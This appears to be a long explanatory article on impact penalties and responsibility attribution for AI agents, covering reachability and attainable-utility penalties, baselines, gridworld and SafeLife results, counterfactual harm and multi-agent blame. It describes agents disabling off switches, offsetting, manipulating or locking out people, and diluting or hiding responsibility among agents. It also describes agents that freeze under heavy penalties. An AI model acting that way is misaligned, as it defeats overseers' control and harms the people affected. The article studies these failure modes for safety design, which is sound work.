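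A penalty could simply measure whether the agent can still reach the baseline state. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can't, and the penalty is already at its maximum. The agent could break ninety-nine more at no extra cost. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big).$$

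It measures how much harder it is, on average, to reach each state $y$ from the actual state $s$ than from the baseline $s'$. Take three vases, each whole or broken, which gives eight possible states. With all three whole and $\gamma_r = 1$, the agent can reach all eight. After it breaks one, it can reach only the four in which that vase is broken, so the deviation is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, and the deviation is 7/8.

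The example also shows a weakness of treating every state alike. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty is 0.5 for the first vase, 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the third, although the owner presumably values them equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, measures changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which can be random. For each, the agent learns a value $Q_i(s,a)$, the total discounted reward it could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

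$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|,$$

which Turner and colleagues divide by a scaling term and multiply by a weight $\lambda$ before subtracting it from the reward. A broken vase reduces the value of every goal that needs a whole vase. Random goals can therefore detect the damage even if nobody has thought to mention vases. Krakovna and colleagues point out that attainable utility includes relative reachability as a special case, in which there is one auxiliary goal for reaching each state, under certain conditions.

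Relative reachability as defined above counts only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also counts gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that is about to be switched off can increase its ability to achieve nearly every goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not count that increase. Krakovna and colleagues reply that counting gains can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

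The agent can learn the values $Q_i$ without a forward model, but the comparison then misses some delayed effects. $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of doing nothing for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal. If the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, disabling it now seems to change very little. In an example by Turner and colleagues, the penalty is 1 when it should be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 with their discount factor of 0.996. Rollouts correct this, but they require a forward model.

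### Gridworlds and SafeLife, 2018 to 2020

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple reinforcement learning agents with each combination of baseline and deviation measure. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 because they took the dish away. With either inaction baseline, the scores were close to 1.

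In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. An agent penalised using discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0, because it put the vase back on the belt to offset the penalty. Every measure did well with the stepwise baseline. An undiscounted version of relative reachability that counted only losses also avoided offsetting with the inaction baseline, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so there was no penalty to offset.

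Turner and colleagues changed one feature of their method at a time and ran each version in five gridworlds. In two of the worlds, all the versions below avoided the harm being tested, which was pushing a crate into a corner in one and bumping into a person in the other. The other three worlds tested whether the agent would let itself be switched off, leave a rescued vase alone, and let a pallet reach a person.

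| Version of attainable utility preservation | Accepts shutdown | Leaves the vase alone | Lets the pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counts only losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| No model, so no rollouts | No | Yes | Yes |

The full method used 30 random auxiliary goals, though five were enough. The results match the arithmetic of the two conveyor belts, but the worlds were tiny and the planning agents had perfect models of them. The results therefore show which incentives each penalty creates when the agent knows exactly what would happen if it did nothing.

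SafeLife, a test environment described in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), is much harder to predict. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and the experimenters measure how much it disturbs fragile green patterns that don't affect its reward. Some levels contain spawners, which create new yellow cells at random.

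Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a starting-state penalty for every cell that differed from its original value. On levels where nothing else changed, a moderate penalty reduced the damage, but a large one made the agents do almost nothing. On levels with spawners, agents lost points for cells they had not created, which encouraged them to destroy the newly generated patterns and, in an otherwise empty region, the spawners themselves. The agents disturbed the yellow patterns more with the penalty than without it. This is interference in an environment that, unlike the sushi example, was not designed around a single object.

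To score the agents, Wainwright and Eckersley used a different baseline. They compared the average positions of cells over 1,000 states after the agent's run with the averages from a run without the agent. Comparing averages reduces the effect of random differences between the runs but requires a full simulation. They therefore considered this baseline suitable for testing but not for training, and suggested that agents might learn their own approximate simulations.

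In a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents in SafeLife with attainable utility preservation and a single auxiliary goal, which was the output of a network that had learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. On levels with spawners, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward on those levels.

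The results varied more on levels without spawners. The method reduced side effects to about 28% of the unpenalised agent's on one set of levels, but only to 63% on another and about 75% on a third. On the last two, agents trained with the starting-state penalty caused less damage but also earned less reward. This is reasonable because the agent causes almost every change on those levels, so the starting state is already a good baseline. The researchers tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. With a high enough penalty weight, the agents stopped moving.

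### Work since 2025

More recent projects still compare each action with a reference action, but they often change what they compare. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to the original form. Its agent crosses a small grid that contains breakable vats. As in attainable utility preservation, the agent learns values for random goals and compares each action with doing nothing, but it loses points only when an action lowers those values.

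In a layout with an empty vat on the shortest route, an agent with no penalty left 3.8% of the vats intact, and an agent with the penalty left 99.5% intact. In another layout, a person was trapped in the vat, and the agent had to smash it to free them. An agent with no penalty rescued the person 98.7% of the time, apparently because smashing the vat was also a shortcut. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Tong and colleagues then added a term that rewards actions that improve the other person's situation, which the agent estimates from its own experience of being trapped. This raised the rescue rate to 99.8%, and the agent still left empty vats alone in the first layout.

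*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises harm instead of general deviation. The agent maximises the outcome minus a weight times the harm rate of its action relative to a reference action. The designer can choose the reference or take it from an existing policy. For an early-stage patient, for instance, the risks of surgery look different compared with a less invasive treatment than compared with no treatment.

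*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reuses the formula of attainable utility preservation but replaces the learned values with scores from overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjusts the penalty's weight after each observed failure. The penalty therefore measures how differently the overseers rate two actions, which may not match how differently the actions change the world.

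Much of the work on agents built on language models doesn't use an impact penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests for side effects before release, and guards that give each tool call only the permissions it needs or block actions that are hard to reverse. Blocking such actions has the same purpose as a reachability penalty, but the guard is outside the model and does not change its reward.

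An agent trained with any kind of penalty also needs a task reward. Under the stepwise baseline, the null action always has a penalty of zero and no other action can have a lower one, so doing nothing is always optimal for an agent with no task reward. *RLVP* (2026) found the same problem with a penalty for breaking checkable rules. Agents trained on that penalty alone did not complete the task in any run. The paper advises designers to penalise only actions, never omissions.

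### When doing nothing is dangerous

A car on a motorway cannot stop safely the way a cleaning robot usually can. If a stepwise penalty counts changes in either direction, an agent driving the car loses points for steering round a bend, because the car would have crashed if the agent had done nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that such an agent might treat not steering as the least disruptive choice.

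A penalty that counts only losses doesn't punish steering, but it can fail to punish damage the agent causes. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that spills coffee over the seats while driving a car on a winding road. At every moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, which would presumably ruin the seats anyway, so the spill incurs no penalty. The ordinary inaction baseline doesn't always help because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, if the agent takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving in the starting state.

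The obvious reply is to choose a better reference than the null action. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, and Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy that experts know to be safe, but both say such a policy is hard to define for every task. In the comments on Vika's post, Alexander Turner proposes training a simpler agent and using its behaviour as the default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a related proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to use an agent that always hands the decision to a human as the reference.

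This reply seems right, because an own effect is always relative to a stated alternative, and the definition doesn't require that alternative to be inaction. A forward model could learn the results of following the road just as it learns the results of standing still. But the agent is then not penalised for any damage that the reference policy would also do. For example, if a car that follows the road would splash a cyclist, the agent can splash the cyclist without penalty. The designer therefore has to be confident that the reference policy is safe, and not just normal.

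### Which effects are bad

Knowing that an agent caused a change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for releasing a greater mass of waste than an idle plant would. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The system causes the waste in both cases, so the baseline is correct, but the penalty favours the toxic reaction because it releases less mass. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, since a high weight leads the system to shut the plant and a low one still favours the toxic reaction. The same penalty would discourage a system that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

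Better prediction can make this worse. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent with a powerful physics model can foresee many more consequences of each movement, most of them trivial. If the penalty counts them all, the agent may do nothing. Making the model less accurate would be a poor solution because the agent also needs it to foresee the broken vase.

One reply is that the deviation measure can separate serious effects from trivial ones without information about what people value. In the comments on Vika's post, Armstrong objects that a penalty must be designed to treat killing a pedestrian as bad and startling a pigeon as fine. Vika answers that killing the pedestrian removes many more options, so relative reachability and attainable utility would both penalise it more. That may be true, but it doesn't help much with the chemical plant unless the agent's auxiliary goals happen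 to depend on clean air.

Turner concedes part of the objection in the same discussion. If a vase breaks on the other side of the planet, this may not affect an agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals, because the agent would never have used the vase. Some choices, such as whether to harm pigeons or cats, also depend on human values. Turner mainly hopes that impact penalties will stop very capable agents from gaining power, which may require less knowledge of what people care about. Vika expects that agents could get some of that knowledge by observing how people have arranged the world.

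In office software, the designer can sometimes judge changes by permission instead. *Task Success Is Not Enough* proposes making the limits of the user's authorisation explicit and checking every change against them. Deleting even one calendar entry without permission is then wrong, though the agent may delete a thousand if the user asks. This works only if someone has set the limits, which is easier for a calendar than for a room full of vases.

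The stepwise baseline also treats every failure to help as harmless. One commenter asked Vika whether letting someone die by doing nothing should count against an agent. Vika replied that if nobody had deployed the agent and someone had died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. This fits the definition of an own effect, but an agent penalised this way would leave the person in the vat. Tong and colleagues got their agent to smash the vat only by adding a separate reward for helping.

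## Assigning a single event when chance or other people also contributed

Suppose the draught alone topples the vase on 20% of mornings, and the vase falls on 50% of the mornings when the robot passes. Passing therefore raises the probability of a fall by 0.3, which is the robot's average own effect compared with staying away. If the robot passes this morning and the vase falls, the owner can't tell from this average whether the robot caused the fall.

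### A vase that might have fallen anyway

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity. This is the probability that an event would not have happened without a possible cause, given that both the cause and the event did happen. With $x$ for the robot passing, $x'$ for the robot staying away, and $y$ and $y'$ for the vase falling and standing,

$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y),$$

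where $y'_{x'}$ means that the vase would have stood if the robot had stayed away. Unlike the average effect, this concerns only the mornings on which the robot passed and the vase fell.

We can imagine sorting 100 mornings by whether the vase would fall with the robot and whether it would fall without it. The robot may sometimes prevent a fall, because its box can block the draught.

| How often the robot blocks a harmful draught | Vase falls either way | Falls only if the robot passes | Falls only if the robot stays away | Stands either way | Probability of necessity |
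|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 30/50 = 0.6 |
| Half the time | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 40/50 = 0.8 |
| Always | 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50/50 = 1 |

In every row, the vase falls on 50 mornings if the robot always passes and on 20 if it always stays away. The averages are the same, but the probability that the robot caused a given fall ranges from 0.6 to 1. Tian and Pearl derive these limits in general. If $p_1$ is the probability of a fall with the robot and $p_0$ the probability without it, and the robot's timing has nothing to do with the wind, then

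$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}.$$

With $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_0 = 0.2$, the limits are 0.6 and 1. If the robot never prevents a fall, the answer is exactly 0.6. Nobody can narrow the limits without a further assumption. Watching more mornings would give better estimates of $p_1$ and $p_0$, but it wouldn't show which row is right, because an observer sees only one of the two outcomes each morning.

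The lower limit equals $1 - p_0/p_1$, so it exceeds one half whenever the cause more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubling of risk as a test of legal responsibility, and that this is a cautious reading of "more probable than not". The robot multiplies the risk by 2.5, so it more likely than not caused this morning's fall.

A forward model that outputs only the two probabilities leaves the same gap. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explain what is missing. To work out what would have happened on one occasion, they rewrite the model so that the next state is a fixed function of the current state, the action and some random noise:

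$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, u_t).$$

Keeping the noise $u_t$ fixed and changing only the action gives the alternative outcome for that occasion. In the table, the noise determines which column a morning belongs to. Many functions can reproduce the same probabilities but give different alternative outcomes, as in the three rows. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a class of functions that rules out one kind of unintuitive answer, and they warn that this choice can significantly affect claims about causes.

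Measuring more of the circumstances would narrow the limits. Suppose a wind gauge shows strong gusts on 20% of mornings, and that without the robot the vase always falls on those mornings and never on the others. A forward model that takes the gauge reading as input would predict that, without the robot, the vase falls on gusty mornings but not on still ones, so the robot caused any fall on a still morning. Knowledge of how the room works can also narrow the limits, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to use such knowledge even when it is incomplete. For instance, if the designer knows that the box is too low to block the wind, only the first row of the table remains possible.

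The limits also change if the robot chooses when to pass. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with invented data about a drug. In an experiment, 1.6% of the patients given the drug died, compared with 1.4% of the others. The drug therefore seems to have caused only one in eight of the deaths among those who took it. Outside the experiment, half of the patients chose the drug. Of these, 0.2% died, compared with 2.8% of those who refused it.

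The experiment shows that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. But the patients who refused it and died already make up 1.4% of all patients, which is half of 2.8%. So none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug caused every death among them. Similarly, a designer could learn more from a robot's ordinary records combined with a trial in which it passes the vase at random times than from either alone.

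### Equal averages, unequal harm

Two actions can have the same average effect but affect individuals differently, which also matters when an agent is choosing between them. *Counterfactual harm* describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to a survival rate of 80%, so an agent that looks only at survival rates cannot tell them apart, but doctors prefer the first treatment, which never kills.

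The table of mornings explains the difference. Compared with no treatment, the safer treatment saves 30 patients in every hundred and kills none who would have lived. The riskier one saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived, if a patient's reaction to it is unrelated to whether they would have recovered untreated. Richens and Thompson define the harm of an action $a$ that led to outcome $y$ in circumstances $x$ as

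$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\},$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action, $y^*$ is an outcome that might have followed it, and $U$ is the value of an outcome to the person affected. The formula counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for the safer treatment and 0.1 for the riskier one. An agent that maximises $U - \lambda h$ with $\lambda = 1$ therefore scores them at 0.8 and 0.7.

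Such a penalty can also remove a reason to interfere. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has made a risky investment, and an AI assistant can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant penalised for variation in her return never makes the trade. If the penalty is large enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment, much like the agent that took the sushi off the belt, because it counts every loss as one it caused, including losses from ordinary market movements. An assistant penalised for harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return.

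Measuring harm can also reveal damage that the previous section's comparison of probabilities would miss. Suppose gusts would topple a vase on 20 mornings in every hundred. A robot blocks all of those gusts but knocks the vase over on 20 still mornings. The vase falls 20% of the time with or without the robot, so the penalty is zero, although the robot caused every fall that happened. The harm is 0.2, offset by an equal benefit from the falls the robot prevented.

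Counterfactual harm is difficult to measure. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, lists it among the quantities that critics object to because no experiment could test the assumptions needed to estimate them. The first robot's harm, for example, could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Experiments can measure the probabilities of outcomes under each action, so Carey suggests comparing those when measuring impact. Richens and Thompson reply that one can still calculate an upper limit on harm when the causal model is unknown. Attributing the upper limit of 0.5 to the robot would be cautious, but it might mean blaming the robot for 20 falls in every hundred that the draught would have caused.

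### Several causes that were each enough

Comparing an event with what would have happened without one person's action can clear everyone involved, even when the alternative is known exactly. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern consider an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. If any one voter had switched sides, the candidate would still have won 10 to 1, so by this test no single vote caused the victory.

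Chockler and Halpern instead count how far the situation is from one in which a voter would have made the difference. If $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to reach such a situation, the voter's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

If the vote is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter's switch could change the winner, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, any one of the six voters on the winning side could have changed the result alone, so each of them has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0 for the winner's victory.

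These numbers add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and to 6 in the close one, so they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the degree lies between 0 and 1 but doesn't behave like a probability. A designer who multiplied a penalty by it would impose more than three times as much total penalty for the close vote as for the unanimous one, though the result is the same. Each agent's penalty would also shrink as more agents joined in. At 1,001 to 0, each voter's degree is 1/501. An agent could therefore reduce its own penalty by recruiting others to help do damage that it could have done alone.

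The order of events also matters. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so if we count Suzy's throw as a cause only when the bottle would have survived without it, her throw doesn't count. Neither does the action of a robot that knocks over a vase one second before a gust would have. Chockler and Halpern's method gives Billy a degree of responsibility of 0, provided the model includes whose rock hit the bottle as well as who threw.

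Suzy's degree depends on which alternatives the model allows. If it allows us to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, then her throw made the difference and her degree is 1. If it doesn't, because an accurate throw by Billy would have hit if hers had not, then we have to suppose that Billy didn't throw. That is one change, so her degree is 1/2.

A forward model can supply these alternatives only if it predicts the intermediate steps. A model that predicts only the room's final state will predict a broken vase whether the robot, the gust, or both are present, so it won't show that the robot's box reached the vase first.

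Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent believed before it acted. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected, given its beliefs:

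$$\text{blame} = \sum_{i} P(\text{situation } i) \times \text{responsibility in situation } i.$$

A forward model could provide the probabilities. But if the designer uses the robot's own model, a robot that never foresaw the broken vase has no blame for it, which brings back the incentive to predict poorly. Chockler and Halpern also allow blame to be judged by what someone should have known. By that standard, a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure has a great deal of blame, even though they have none relative to what they believed. The designer could set that standard for a robot with a separate, better model.

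### When a person reacts

A person, unlike a draught, can respond to what the robot does. Suppose the robot pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it. The person could not have broken it without the push, so the robot's own effect, measured against doing nothing, includes the breakage. Most people would still put much of the responsibility on the person.

In 2018 Alexander Turner looked for a rule that would penalize an agent for its own effects but not for other people's decisions. Turner was concerned about what he called clinginess, in which an agent stops other people from having effects as well as limiting its own. It is hard to say where an agent's effects end. Someone might start a forest fire by lighting it, by talking another person into it, by inciting them without meaning to, or through a long chain of small events. In each case, the fire happens if they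 act and not otherwise. Turner assumed that the agent could predict everything perfectly, including people, and worked through three increasingly realistic settings.

In the one-off setting, the person and the agent each make a single choice. The rule holds the person's choice fixed and penalises every effect that would follow from the agent's choice but not from the agent doing nothing. This works because the person cannot react to what the agent does.

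In the stationary setting, the agent and the person press buttons repeatedly, and no press changes which buttons are available or what the buttons do. The person may now press a button because of something the agent did. The one-off rule would attribute this press to the agent, since the person wouldn't have pressed the button if the agent had done nothing. Turner instead compares the plan with a case in which the agent does nothing but the person behaves as if they had watched it carry out the plan. The person presses the button in both cases, so its effect cancels out.

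The pushed vase belongs to the iterative setting, where actions change what is possible later. The stationary rule fails here because, in its comparison, the person tries to break the vase as if the robot had pushed it, but the robot never did. The vase stays whole in that comparison, so the rule attributes the person's decision to the robot. Turner therefore goes through the plan one action at a time and compares stopping just after each action with stopping just before it, much as the stepwise baseline does. By the time the person breaks the vase, the push has already happened in both versions, so the robot's current action makes no difference to the breakage.

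Turner added that an effect should count only if it happens when the full plan is carried out. Suppose a robot pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. The vase would break if the robot stopped between the two actions, but this breakage shouldn't count because the full plan includes the catch.

This keeps the robot from being penalized for the person's decision only if the comparison leaves out the person's later reaction. If the inaction rollout predicts that reaction, the robot is penalized for the breakage when it pushes. Victoria Krakovna drew this distinction in a later exchange with Turner. After the agent has acted, people's reactions are part of the stepwise baseline, so the agent gains nothing by preventing them. Before it acts, a rollout that includes their reactions gives it a reason to prefer actions that will lead people to change less. Krakovna wasn't sure this should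 count as clinginess, but Turner thought it was a problem because the agent could restrict people's reactions in advance.

### Restricting people or acting through them

Turner concluded that a designer faces a trade-off in deciding whether to penalize an agent for people's reactions. The agent can gain by restricting people if it is penalized for their reactions, or by getting them to do its damage if it isn't.

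The earlier robot earns 10 points for delivering a box, loses 1 for the detour round the vase and loses 5 for breaking it. If the robot loses no points for how people react to it, it could tell a person that the vase is dangerous, wait for them to smash it, and take the shortcut for 10 points instead of 9. If it loses the 5 points when the person smashes the vase in response, this plan earns only 5, so it takes the detour.

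Now suppose the person will respond to the delivery by rearranging the room, which counts as a deviation of 5. If the robot is penalized for this reaction, it has 4 points left after the detour. It could prevent the reaction by locking the person out first. If a locked door counts as a deviation of 2, the robot locks it and has 7 points left. It leaves the door open if a locked door counts as 6, because locking it would leave only 3 points.

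Krakovna's reply to Turner depends on the size of that last number. Krakovna argued that keeping people from acting is itself a large effect, so an agent penalized for their reactions might avoid influencing them unduly, which would be a good result. Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset. Krakovna's reply is persuasive for a locked door, but less so for subtle restrictions, such as delivering the box when the person is out, which may add little to a deviation measure.

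They agreed that letting an agent act through people is dangerous. Turner noted that the agent could threaten or coerce people directly. He asked how a measure with no information about human values could distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something after which they decide to break it for their own reasons.

Krakovna suggested that the conflict might really be between manipulation and offsetting. The stepwise comparison discourages offsetting but permits manipulation, while comparing with an agent that never acted does the reverse. Some combination of the two might avoid both problems. But Turner pointed out that if an agent never acted, its developers would probably decide the design had failed and try another one. The world used for comparison would then contain the effects of a different AI system.

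Carey describes another approach, using the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Such a system may learn to change users' opinions so that they click more. An impact penalty on changes in opinion would give it an incentive to control those opinions to keep them near the baseline. The designer could instead reward it for the clicks users would have made if they had seen neutral posts that left their opinions alone. Changing opinions then doesn't increase the system's reward, so it has no incentive to encourage or prevent such changes.

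For the robot, this would mean calculating its reward as if the person had not reacted to it. Persuading the person to smash the vase would no longer increase the reward, because the calculation would treat the vase as still in the robot's way. But the robot could still influence the person by accident, and its reward would not discourage that. Carey recommends this approach when the concern is deliberate manipulation, and an impact penalty when the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants to prevent any departure from it.

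All of these rules need a forward model that predicts people, and some need it to predict how people would behave if they had seen something else. That is much harder than predicting how a vase falls. The same ability would help an agent find a remark that gets a person to smash the vase. A forward model can show that the person's reaction depends on the agent's action, but it cannot show who should be held responsible for the reaction.

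*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) takes the part of an action's effect that works through later decisions and divides it among the agents who made those decisions. It does this by letting some agents respond to a changed action while holding the others to what they actually did. A designer could use this to see how much of a robot's effect was direct and how much passed through people, and choose a different penalty for each.

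### Dividing an outcome among artificial agents

That paper divides the effect using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that Turner had also suspected might help. A participant's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on joining a group, taken over every order in which the participants could join. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the method to agents whose actions have uncertain results.

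In Mu and Najib's example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the cars had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash if that group behaves as it did and every other car does its best to avoid one.

| Cars that behave as they did | Probability of a crash |
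|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car adds 0.48 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.64. The second adds 0.08 or 0.4, so its share is 0.24. The first car's share is larger because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk if both had braked, and it is assigned to neither car.

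Given that the other car didn't brake, the first car would have reduced the risk by 0.8 by braking, and the second by 0.4. These own effects add up to 1.2, more than the 0.88 that the cars could have prevented together. The Shapley value avoids this double counting, as it does in the election.

| Measure, for each winning voter | Vote of 11 to 0 | Vote of 6 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own effect on the result | 0 | 1 |
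| Degree of responsibility | 1/6 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 1/11 | 1/6 |

Only the Shapley shares add up to 1 in both votes, which would make them more convenient for a designer who wants to divide a fixed penalty. But the cars' shares divide the probability of a crash, not an actual crash, so they don't show whether this crash was part of the unavoidable 12%. Mu and Najib consider agents that weigh their expected reward against their share of responsibility. They show how to calculate combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. They don't claim to have settled the question of moral responsibility.

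Causes are harder to identify when agents react to each other. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under a widely used definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, the test can hold other actions at their actual values. If the assassin still poisoned the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

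Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that also considers what each agent knew when it acted. Under this definition, the bodyguard is not responsible. They tested the definitions on agents playing the card game Goofspiel. The largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility from correcting for problems of this kind ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to assign responsibility.

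They also found that an agent could reduce its responsibility by having a worse policy. Under Chockler and Halpern's method, an assassin who poisons a victim's water, and would not have tried again, has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degree falls to 1/2 if the assassin would have poisoned the water later after not doing so the first time, because preventing the death then takes two changes. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not letting an agent's own further misdeeds reduce its responsibility. Without the correction, a software agent could halve its penalty for deleting a file by being ready to delete it again.

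An agent's effect can be hard to measure when other agents would have caused the same harm. Suppose one agent deletes a file that two others would each have deleted otherwise. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents among AI agents, replays a recorded run without one agent's action and measures how much the probability of harm falls. If the others are free to respond in the replay, one of them deletes the file, and the first agent's measured effect is zero. Removing all three agents' actions saves the file, so their joint effect is 1. The gap between the joint and separate effects is a warning that the agents may have spread an act among themselves to hide who was responsible.

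To identify the agent that actually deleted the file, the investigator runs the replay again without the first agent's action and keeps the other two agents inactive, as they were in the original run. The file now survives, so the first agent's action was a cause. *HANSARD* requires the effect to be clearly above a stated threshold over many replays, because agents may behave differently each time. It also reports how many other agents the investigator had to keep inactive, here two. It does not convert that number into a degree of responsibility, because $k$ in Chockler and Halpern's formula counts changes to what actually happened, and keeping these two agents inactive changes nothing.

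This method depends on a reliable record of which agent did what. It relies less on a forward model than the rules for human reactions do, because an investigator can rerun the software agents instead of predicting their behavior.

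## How people misjudge what they caused, and how artificial agents can err alike

People can't rerun their actions to find out what they caused, as an investigator can rerun a group of software agents to find out which of them deleted a file. They judge instead from how an action felt and what happened next. Psychologists can design experiments in which they know the true cause of a change and the participant doesn't. In such experiments, participants have credited themselves with changes that had another cause (over-attribution) and failed to credit themselves with changes they caused (under-attribution).

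### When the prediction fails

Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control, in which they feel their arm move and believe that another person or force is moving it. Others believe that someone else has put a thought into their mind. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* traces the best-known explanation to Chris Frith, who argued in 1992 that both experiences occur when the comparator fails to match predicted effects with actual ones. Helmholtz's brain made a comparable mistake when he pressed on his eyelid and the room seemed to move.

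If Frith was right, these patients should have trouble with tasks that depend on predicting their own movements. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* (Leptourgos and Corlett, 2020) reviews studies that fit this prediction. Frith and a colleague tested 23 patients and found that those with schizophrenia corrected fewer of their movement errors without visual cues. In a study of touch, patients with hallucinations or passivity symptoms (the feeling that something else controls one's actions or thoughts) felt their own touch as strongly as another person's.

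The force-matching task is a more exact measure. When healthy people try to reproduce a force by pressing on their own finger, they press too hard. *Evidence for Sensory Prediction Deficits in Schizophrenia* compared 20 patients with 20 healthy volunteers on this task. The patients' own touch felt significantly less weakened to them, so they matched the force more accurately. Participants also reproduced the force with a joystick, which doesn't engage the prediction. A general problem with remembering or producing forces should have affected both versions, so the comparison helps to isolate the prediction.

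Inattention and low motivation don't easily explain why an illness would make people better at a task. But the result concerns people with a diagnosis of schizophrenia, many of whom don't have delusions of control. A study of 14 patients' eye movements is more specific to that symptom. Patients with more severe delusions of control cancelled less of the visual motion that their own eyes produced. Medication could also explain differences between patients and volunteers. Asimakidou, Job and Kilteni (2022) avoided this problem in *The positive dimension of schizotypy is associated with a reduced attenuation* by testing 100 healthy people. Those with more traits resembling hallucinations and delusions showed less weakening of the sensation of their own touch.

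These findings are correlations, and weaker attenuation alone isn't enough to explain a delusion. People who use a slider in the force-matching task feel the force at nearly full strength, but they don't conclude that someone else is moving the slider. Some other factor must lead a person from an unpredicted sensation to the belief that someone else caused it.

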